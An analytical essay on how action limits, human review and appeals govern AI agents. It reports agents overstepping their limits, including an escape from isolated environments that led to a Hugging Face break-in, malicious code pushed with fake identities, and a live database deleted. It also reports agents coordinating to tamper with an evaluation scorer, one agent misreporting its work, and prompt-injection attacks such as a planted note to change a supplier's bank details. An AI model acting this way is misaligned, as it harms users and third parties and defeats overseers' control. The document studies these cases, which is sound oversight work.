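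That does not make limits unnecessary, because in large-scale testing cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model. Limits also seem to reduce task completion less as models improve. CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before seeing any data, and stronger models are better at this. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

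### When an agent has more access than its task needs

In these tests, an outsider tries to misdirect the agent, but agents have also exceeded their authority while pursuing their assigned tasks. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) distinguishes agents that break their containment from agents that misuse access they already have.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that AI agents had misused their access during a hacking test. The test gave seven models a challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to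 a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. No agent escaped its test environment. AISI had not applied the fine-grained control on network access that it already used in all its other evaluations, and it had no monitoring designed to watch these runs in real time. General security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

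Default deny is meant for cases like this, which critics could cite as a harm that no rule foresaw. AISI could have permitted downloads from listed sites and blocked everything else without anticipating the use of a fake identity. The rule would still have needed care, because permission to visit a site can include permission to post on it.

A similar gap can damage a business in ordinary use. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it could still write to live data, and nothing outside the model enforced his instruction. He later recovered the records, although the agent had wrongly told him this was impossible. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

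### When the limit itself fails

The attack on Hugging Face is harder for supporters of action limits to explain, because OpenAI had set limits and its agents got past them. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in isolated environments without internet access, and it meant the agents to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet, exchanged messages on an improvised board and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model drove most of the activity.

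The limit that failed was around a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The isolated environments were allowed to contact it, and it had its own internet connection. OpenAI had not understood earlier warning signs. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access.

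METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, who summarises their findings (Greenblatt, 2026). From July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board to help each other cheat on the evaluation, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Many already had the answer but believed the scorer would reject it if they had obviously cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

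According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued goals their developers did not intend) as of security. This supports the critics' view that limits alone are not enough. An agent that keeps looking for a way past a limit is more likely to find a flaw in the software enforcing it, and ordinary software has many flaws. But the agents got through at a weak point in the limits, which is also a reason to build stronger ones.

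The evidence about which limits failed comes mainly from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work by three people at OpenAI's premises, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation.

### Harm built from permitted steps

One response to the break-in is to enforce limits with software simple enough to verify. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a prototype that runs each agent and tool in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel's developers have proved mathematically that, in certain configurations, a program can affect only what it has explicit permission to affect. The prototype does not use one of those configurations, but it illustrates the problems that remain when enforcement works.

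Alhindi gave each agent only the functions its task required and ran 249 AgentDojo attacks three times each, using GPT-4o-mini. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that agents made to functions they had not been given. The attacks that still succeeded used only functions the user's own task needed. In about half of them, an agent that was allowed to pay a bill sent money to the attacker. The test conditions were favourable because Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's model answers, and a real delegator would probably grant more.

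In a harsher version, a script took full control of the agent and attempted every step of the attack. The kernel stopped 73% of the attacks, and the rest again needed only permitted functions. Ma and Schmid likewise found that each of SecureClaw's four remaining failures was a permitted action aimed at the wrong person or object. Better rules would stop some of these failures, for example by requiring an attestation that the payee is the supplier named on the order.

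Teams of agents make the problem worse, because each agent can stay within its limits while the team does harm. Alhindi built a team to pay a company's invoices. Only one agent could read suppliers' emails, and approving and making payments required two others. An attacker's email, sent from a supplier's usual address, contained a genuine invoice and a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents passed the note along until it reached the coordinating agent, and in seven runs that agent changed the supplier's account. Every message and action was permitted. No money was lost in the test, because the agents had approved the invoices with the old details, but later payments would have gone to the new account.

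Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent. A check of the whole team's permissions had predicted the danger before any agent ran, although checking each agent separately had found nothing wrong. The team-wide check needs a fixed team, so it would not suit agents that create new agents as they work.

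Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness in CaMeL. They used it to protect three agents separately, then asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hidden instruction in the applicant database passed from one agent to another as part of an ordinary request, and the last agent emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers' solution keeps instructions and data in separate channels when one agent calls another. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% with the separate channels.

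Caps on totals solve this problem only when the harm grows with something the system counts. A cap on deletions would have saved most of Lemkin's records. But a spending cap would not stop a wrongful account closure or a change to a supplier's bank details. If the company in Alhindi's test paid three suppliers $4,000 a month each, an attacker who changed all three accounts could collect $12,000 in a month while total spending looked normal. Similarly, a cap on the number of emails would not stop a single email from leaking an entire database.

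Capping each agent separately would also have done little at OpenAI, where 1,200 agents limited to 100 outside requests a day each could still have made 120,000 a day in total. None of these studies tested a cap on total actions. AgentDojo would be a poor test of one because many of its attacks need only a single harmful action.

### Evaluations and ordinary use

Every attacked case in AgentDojo contains a planted instruction, so its percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's 2,000 daily claims contained such an instruction, then at Alhindi's rates the unprotected agent would obey about one a day and the limited agent about one a week. If only one claim in 100,000 did, the unprotected agent would obey three or four a year and the limited agent one every two years. Nobody has published how often refund claims contain planted instructions,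 so the retailer cannot work out from these tests how much a limit would save.

The two incidents from July 2026 also happened in unusual conditions. AISI and OpenAI had both reduced the models' normal safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from that group. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing and cannot yet say how likely it is there.

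An ordinary refund agent has an easier task and normally runs with its safeguards in place, so it has less reason to look for a way around its limits. But it works with real accounts every day, and most retailers have fewer security staff than OpenAI. The incident with Lemkin's database shows that an agent in ordinary use can do serious damage without an attacker or an attempt to escape, but not how often this happens.

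### Measuring whether limits work

The most useful figure would be the number of harmful actions per million actions taken by deployed agents, broken down by whether the agent defeated a limit, avoided it or stayed within it. If most of the harm came from agents that stayed within their limits, the critics would be right that stronger enforcement would achieve little. Companies would also have to count the legitimate actions they refused, because otherwise the strictest limits would always look best.

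A retailer could test a limit by applying it to a random half of its agent's decisions. If each group had 1,000 decisions a day and one in every 10,000 was harmful without the limit, the retailer would expect about 36 harmful decisions a year in the group without it. If the limit halved the rate, the group with it would have about 18, and a year's data would probably reveal the difference. For harms that occur once in a million decisions, many companies would have to pool their data. To test caps on totals, testers would need to try to cause a large loss through small permitted steps, with and without the cap.

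Rare and severe incidents require detailed investigation instead. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators would also need permission to examine the safeguards, which METR did not have under its agreement with OpenAI.

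## Can people review decisions as fast as AI systems make them?

Action limits work automatically, so they can keep pace with an AI agent. Human approval, appeals and audits depend on someone having time to understand a decision. Supporters of human approval can answer that a company can hire more reviewers or slow its agent down. Critics expect that most companies will do neither, and that their employees will approve decisions they have not examined. Even with enough time, reviewers may miss mistakes, and hiring more of them would not fix that.

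### Authority without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) set out the critics' argument most fully in *The Responsibility Vacuum*. They consider software companies where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves each change before release. The person has authority if the organisation recognises their right to make the decision. The person has capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the change does and how it could fail well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

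When no more decisions need approval each day than a reviewer can properly check, the reviewer can read the code. When far more need approval, the reviewer still has the right to approve them but relies on substitutes, such as a message that the tests passed. The company's records look the same in both cases, because they show that someone approved a change but not whether that person understood it. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, which may rely on the agent's own report that it had finished the work.

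Romanchuk and Bondar give five conditions for this outcome:

1. AI agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed number of people can check them.
2. Each approval requires a formal act by a person, such as a signature.
3. Nobody is responsible for the decisions as a batch.
4. The organisation puts more pressure on staff to be fast than to be thorough.
5. The organisation assigns authority decision by decision, and not for the batch or the system as a whole.

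More automated tests could make things worse, in their view, because a reviewer with a fixed amount of time will spend more of it reading test results and less reading code. Better tools and training may let a reviewer handle more decisions, but agents can always produce more. That leaves three remedies, each with a drawback.

| Remedy | At the retailer | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system down | The agent decides only as many claims as staff can check | Much of the speed that justified using an agent |
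| Make someone responsible for the whole batch | A manager answers for each week's mistakes | A person who understands each decision; the manager takes the blame for cases she never saw |
| Let the system decide openly | The agent decides alone and the retailer pays for mistakes | Individual responsibility for decisions |

Romanchuk and Bondar add that the legal rules for the third remedy are largely undeveloped. This seems too pessimistic for ordinary consumer claims, since the tribunal in the Moffatt case readily held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot.

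Romanchuk and Bondar derive their argument from definitions and include no field data. They claim that review collapses at a threshold instead of gradually getting worse, but they do not estimate the threshold, so a company cannot use their model to tell whether it has crossed it. They also limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, which would exclude most $12 refunds.

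### How many reviewers the retailer needs

A reviewer who opens the delivery scans as well as the claim might need three minutes per claim. In an eight-hour day she could check 160 claims, so checking all 2,000 would take 12.5 reviewers. If claims arrive seven days a week and staff work five, the retailer would need to employ 17.5 people. With two reviewers on duty, each claim would get about 29 seconds.

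Two reviewers could do more good by checking fewer cases properly. Suppose the agent refuses 300 of the day's claims and pays more than $75 on another 100. The retailer could divide the reviewers' 16 hours like this:

| Decision | Number a day | Number checked | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account closures | 20 | All 20, before they take effect | 12 | 4 |
| Refunds above $75 | 100 | All 100 | 3 | 5 |
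| Refused claims | 300 | 80 at random | 3 | 4 |
| Other refunds | 1,600 | 60 at random | 3 | 3 |

The random samples are meant to find faults that affect many cases. If a fault made the agent wrongly refuse 15 of the 300 claims, a sample of 80 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only three refusals were wrong, the chance would fall to 61%. Either way, nobody would look at the other 220 refusals unless the customers objected. Both percentages assume that the reviewer recognises a mistake when she sees one.

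### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Researchers studied automation bias well before today's AI systems existed. In one experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that alerted them to events but failed to mention six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 88.7 compared with 83.7. An automated system can therefore make an organisation more accurate overall while making its staff worse at catching the system's mistakes.

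Experienced reviewers are better at catching an AI system's errors, but they can still miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real AI system that was wrong so often would probably lose its users' trust.

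Other studies of experts are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four of those tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the others used paid online participants who had no stake in the result and wanted to finish quickly. These participants are a poor guide to how a careful specialist behaves, but they may resemble an employee who has to get through 160 refund claims before going home.

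### Making reviewers accountable for accuracy

Evidence is mixed on whether holding reviewers accountable for their accuracy reduces the problem, as it should if lack of motivation is the cause. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA research abstract, reports the same pattern among students. These comparisons do not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful people may feel more accountable.

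In a hiring experiment reported in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants who were told that the AI system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but telling participants that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. In an earlier flight simulation cited in the paper, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. Accountability can therefore help, but employers cannot rely on it.

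Financial incentives have had similarly uneven effects. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people questions about obscure film details that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and let them decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people without AI advice declined 32% of the time, while those who could ask for it declined 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones raised that 2% to only 8%. The incentives also raised the share of correct answers among people with access to the AI model from 11% to 16%, but people without it got 27% or 28% right. For a reviewer, "I can't tell" is often the best answer, because someone will then call the warehouse.

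The amount of work it takes to approve or reject a decision also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-generated readings of emissions tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. A retailer that makes employees write a report only when they overrule its agent therefore encourages them to approve. Asking for a short justification of every approval, as Singapore's guidance suggests for high-risk actions, would make the work more even.

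Paying people specifically to decide for themselves has looked more promising. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, such payments reduced over-reliance on AI and improved the combined performance of people and AI. Employers would have to design the payments carefully to avoid rewarding staff for overruling correct decisions.

### How often people approve agents' requests

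The best data on everyday approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has traditionally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers, who knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The low rate early in the session shows that fatigue was only part of the problem. Anthropic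 had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. The testers may also have been less careful than someone protecting a live database, because they were working in a test environment and would not have lost their own files if they made a mistake.

If the retailer's reviewers noticed only 13.6% of the wrong refusals in their random sample, their daily chance of finding the fault that affected 15 customers would drop from 99% to about 43%. They would probably still find it within a few days, but hiring more reviewers to use the same method would be an expensive way to find it sooner.

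Many users stop approving individual actions. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose above 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have moved from approving each action to watching for trouble, which can be a sensible use of attention if they can stop the agent in time.

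*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" permits whatever that script contains. Because the study looked only at reports of damage, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

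### How human correction can hide a weak system

Reviewers who catch mistakes can also make the AI system look better than it is. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) separates raw competence, the share of decisions an AI system gets right on its own, from corrected quality, the share that are right after review. He divides corrected quality by raw competence to get the masking index. In his worked example, a system is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. Corrected quality is then 90% and the index is 1.35, so the system looks 35% more competent than it is.

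Suppose the retailer's staff review every claim and catch 80% of the agent's errors. If the agent is right 90% of the time, 98% of final decisions are correct. If a new version is right only 80% of the time, 96% of final decisions are still correct. A manager who saw only the 96% figure might let the agent handle larger refunds, although its errors had doubled from 200 a day to 400. Azevedo recommends recording each decision before and after correction, and using only the first record to decide how much to trust the system. The retailer would also need to check some decisions very carefully, because a count of corrections leaves out the errors that reviewers missed.

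Azevedo also proposes a rule for dividing work that an AI system does under review. If σ is the system's raw competence at a type of task, the amount of that task it should handle under review is proportional to

σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

up to a maximum that depends on how far the delegator trusts the system. The expression is largest when σ is 0.75. It gives 0.25 for a system that is right half the time, 0.32 at 75% and 0.10 at 99%. Azevedo's reasoning is that reviewers rarely find anything to correct in the work of a very good system, and have to redo most of the work of a very bad one.

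The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the agent were right about 75% of small refunds and 99% of account closures, the retailer would put most of its review effort into the refunds, although a wrongful closure does far more harm. The retailer should therefore use the rule only to compare tasks with similar stakes.

A second formula is more useful, because it gives the smallest share of decisions that people must review to reach a quality target:

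share reviewed = (target − σ) ÷ ((1 − σ) × c)

Here c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. In Azevedo's example, the AI system is right 55% of the time, the target is 80% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, so people must review at least 85% of the output. If the retailer's agent is right 95% of the time, the target is 98% and reviewers catch 80% of errors, they must review 75% of claims, which would take 9.4 reviewers a day. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, reviewing every claim would raise accuracy only to 95.7%, so hiring more reviewers could not meet the target.

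Azevedo tested the framework mainly in simulations built on its own assumptions, and did not compare it with strong alternatives. The second formula also assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision into a wrong one, but they sometimes do. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been correct in about two-thirds of those trials.

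### Reviewing fewer decisions and testing the reviewers

Defenders of human approval can accept much of this evidence and ask people to review only irreversible or high-stakes actions. Developers can also reduce the number of other approval requests in several ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, reduced approval requests by 84%. Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. People seem to engage more with plans, since Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual requests. But some of those users may only have wanted a different design, so the higher rate does not show that they were better at spotting danger.

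Decisions that can be reversed may also still need checking. The retailer can reverse a refused refund at any time, but will do so only if someone notices the mistake. The random sample should therefore include refusals, even though they do not need approval beforehand.

Monitoring how often and how quickly reviewers overrule the agent, as Singapore's guidance recommends, can expose the worst cases, such as a reviewer who decides in two seconds, too fast to have read a customer's file. But a high override rate can come from poor judgement as easily as from vigilance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, changing how the experiment presented the advice made people follow it more or less often without making them detectably better at telling good advice from bad. A low rate is also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals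 may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. So a system that widens an agent's permissions after many approvals could be learning from people who had stopped checking.

The retailer could measure this better by planting mistakes, as Anthropic's test did. Each week, it could add ten invented closures with known errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The result would give the retailer a value for c in Azevedo's formula and show whether shorter shifts or clearer files improved it.

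### AI reviewers and who answers for them

The automated check that Anthropic made the default in August 2026 blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people stopped 13.6%, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. An earlier version did less well on harder cases, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of changes does not authorise an agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

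Fast checking also cannot supply missing evidence. The retailer would have to give the AI reviewer the courier's records as well as the warehouse's, or have it refer to a person any closure that rests on a single source.

An AI reviewer cannot answer to a forum for what it approves, so the retailer should answer to the customer for the reviewer's mistakes, as it does for the agent's. Within the retailer, the most workable arrangement is Romanchuk and Bondar's second remedy, with one named manager responsible for the AI reviewer as a whole. The manager would need the authority to change the reviewer's rules or switch it off, and would need regular results from the random samples and planted mistakes.

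That manager could explain to a regulator why she had accepted a certain error rate and what she did when it rose, but not why the agent closed a particular account, because she would never have seen the case. If a customer objected, a person would still need to read the customer's file. Two employees could handle 70 hours of such reviews a week, but they could not review 2,000 claims a day.

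## Do complaints and records lead to correction?

Since staff cannot check every decision, the retailer will learn of many of its agent's mistakes only from customers who object. Supporters of feedback duties and auditable delegation expect objections to expose faults and records to show what caused them. They also expect organisations to be more likely to fix faults if they have to respond to objections. Critics reply that few people complain and hardly anyone reads the records. An organisation may also correct every decision that someone successfully challenges without fixing the cause.

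There are good figures on complaints for American health insurance and for social media moderation in the European Union. Organisations in both settings use AI, but the figures rarely show which decisions it made.

### Appeals by Medicare Advantage patients

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. Private insurers run a version called Medicare Advantage and require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of government data by the health policy research group KFF, found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered.

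About 380,000 refusals changed because someone objected, but nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, so both supporters and critics of appeals can cite these figures.

The appeal figures don't show that four in five refusals are wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the right documents. The 380,000 reversals amount to 9.3% of all refusals. Assuming each reversal corrected a mistake, the figures are consistent with any share of wrong refusals from 9.3%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 97.8%, if every unappealed refusal was wrong.

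A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, shows how easily the two rates get confused. It alleges that an AI tool for predicting how long patients need care after leaving hospital has a 90% error rate, a figure based on how often patients win their appeals. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The government's figures cannot settle the dispute, because insurers have to report their decisions, the appeals and the outcomes, but not whether AI took part.

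Success rates also vary with who appeals and who reviews the appeal. Patients of Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals. Centene's patients won 95.5% of theirs. In traditional Medicare, where the government decides, 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022.

Winning an appeal does not always correct whatever caused the refusal, so the patient may be refused again. Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the owner of a nursing-home chain who said he had to help residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and that they won every time. He has a financial interest in longer stays, and his account does not show how common this is.

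### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to let users complain. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. This is the supporters' best evidence, since courts could have corrected far fewer.

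AI makes many of these decisions. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The company said that 97.6% of its automated removals in the previous half-year were justified. At that rate, its automated removals in the first half of 2026 would include about 2.3 million mistakes.

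The published totals cannot be used to calculate how many users who have a complaint file it. heise online's *50 million times right* reports that the EU's public database holds over 3.6 billion statements of reasons from 266 platforms. But that total and the 165 million appeals may not cover the same platforms or period, so dividing one by the other would not give an appeal rate. Whether users complain also depends on how easy it is. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not comply with the Act.

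Users can also take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that the platforms had upheld these decisions, so counting only the platforms' own reversals understates their mistakes. It adds that the 52% is not an error rate either, because users choose whether to take a dispute this far.

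Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body of this kind, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. It overturned 74% of the decisions where it could see the content, up from 59% in its previous report, according to *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The mix of disputes changed as the caseload grew, so the rise does not prove that moderation got worse.

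The disputes most like the retailer's are over suspended accounts, and the process has barely worked for them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 14,000 requests about suspensions by March 2026, of which over 5,000 fell within its remit. Platforms rarely supplied the content in dispute, so the centre decided fewer than 150 of these cases after seeing it, and it overturned the platform's decision in about a third of those. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can rule for the user by default, and such rulings made up 72% of all its decisions in the year to March 2026. The centre's rulings do not bind platforms, so a user can win and remain locked out. Platforms do not consistently report whether they follow the rulings.

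A low success rate for appeals is just as ambiguous. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple reversed 8 decisions after 370 account appeals. Apple may decide carefully in the first place, or its reviewers may rarely change their minds.

Some harms occur without a decision that anyone could appeal. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who gradually appear less often in clients' searches. The cause may be a change in the ranking system, a fall in demand or a bad rating, but the worker sees only a lack of bookings. Wang suggests that platforms record changes in a worker's ranking alongside the date, the type of job and the work available at the time. A reviewer could then separate the platform's part in the decline from the market's.

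### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can lose individual cases for years without changing its system. The scheme, which used no AI, took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Unless the person could prove otherwise, the government treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment.

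Averaging income over the year fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

People could appeal, and some won on grounds that applied to everyone. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in other cases that year. The government kept using the method and did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. Rulings at Carney's level were not public, so other recipients could not cite them.

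In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government recalculated it as zero, and the case ended without a ruling on averaging. Another recipient, Deanna Amato, persisted with a similar case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It then stopped relying on averaging alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

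Complaints eventually ended Robodebt, but more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. The government expected the scheme to save money, and settling individual cases was cheaper than giving up the method. A duty to correct only the complainant's case would still have let the government settle cases and keep the method. That would have been harder if the government had also been required to publish rulings that affected other people, and to either appeal each such ruling or apply it to every similar case.

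### What public documents about AI agents reveal

Outsiders can study the appeal systems of insurers and platforms, but published work on AI agents seldom describes one. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear way to challenge an agent's actions in only one of 63 public documents. They started from well-known work on tool-using agents, then searched academic databases, software documentation and engineering notes. They included documents that described a system able to act as well as produce text, and that gave enough detail to assess at least two safeguards or functions. These criteria favour detailed documents, so safeguards should have been easier to find in this sample than elsewhere.

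| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Record of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint before a serious action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The criteria for a clear description were strict. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and asking the same model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation. A general promise of human oversight counted as partial unless the document explained when that oversight happened and which actions it covered. If partial descriptions are included, 60 documents describe records, 40 describe recovery and 29 describe challenges, a narrower gap than for clear descriptions alone.

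Shi and DiFranzo argue that the ability to observe an agent can become a substitute for holding anyone accountable. An organisation may add more detailed logs because they look like a solution, without giving anyone the power to stop an action or repair its effects. The user saves time by not watching the agent, but may later have to search a long record for a mistake when it is too late to prevent it.

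As an alternative, they propose following a single action through seven stages. An airline's booking agent that cancels a ticket might face these questions:

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Permission | Did the customer have authority over every traveller on the booking? |
| Action | Which instruction to the booking system cancelled the ticket? |
| Trace | What connects that instruction to the customer's request and the airline's policy? |
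| Checkpoint | Could someone stop the cancellation after seeing its cost and restrictions? |
| Validation | Did the check use the airline's own data, or only the agent's summary? |
| Recovery | Can the airline restore the seat, or must it pay compensation? |
| Contestation | Can another traveller on the booking identify the action and have it reviewed? |

Complaint handling has to be connected to the records of what the AI agent did. An airline could satisfy a checklist by having both a complaints office and a complete log of the agent's actions, but neither would help a stranded passenger if complaints staff cannot see the log.

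Shi and DiFranzo claim only that the public record is lopsided, because a research paper about tool use has little reason to describe a complaints process and nobody has published a second coder's results to show how closely another reader would agree with their counts. The counts also cannot show whether anyone reads the logs of working agents or whether reading them leads to repairs.

### Reading the records

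The emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored and the early alert at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack both support the critics on this point. In each case the record existed in time, but nobody used it to prevent the harm.

Researchers do read the EU's moderation database, so it allows a larger test. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms filed in the database for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own summary reports, which should describe the same decisions.

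The platforms' summaries and the database often disagreed. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative to enforce its content rules, but the database contained about 170,000. X reported almost 21 million such actions and filed none in the database. X also labelled nearly all the decisions it did file as made without automation, even though it had usually acted on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked no database entries as fully automated. The database therefore misstates how often AI makes the decision on several of the largest platforms.

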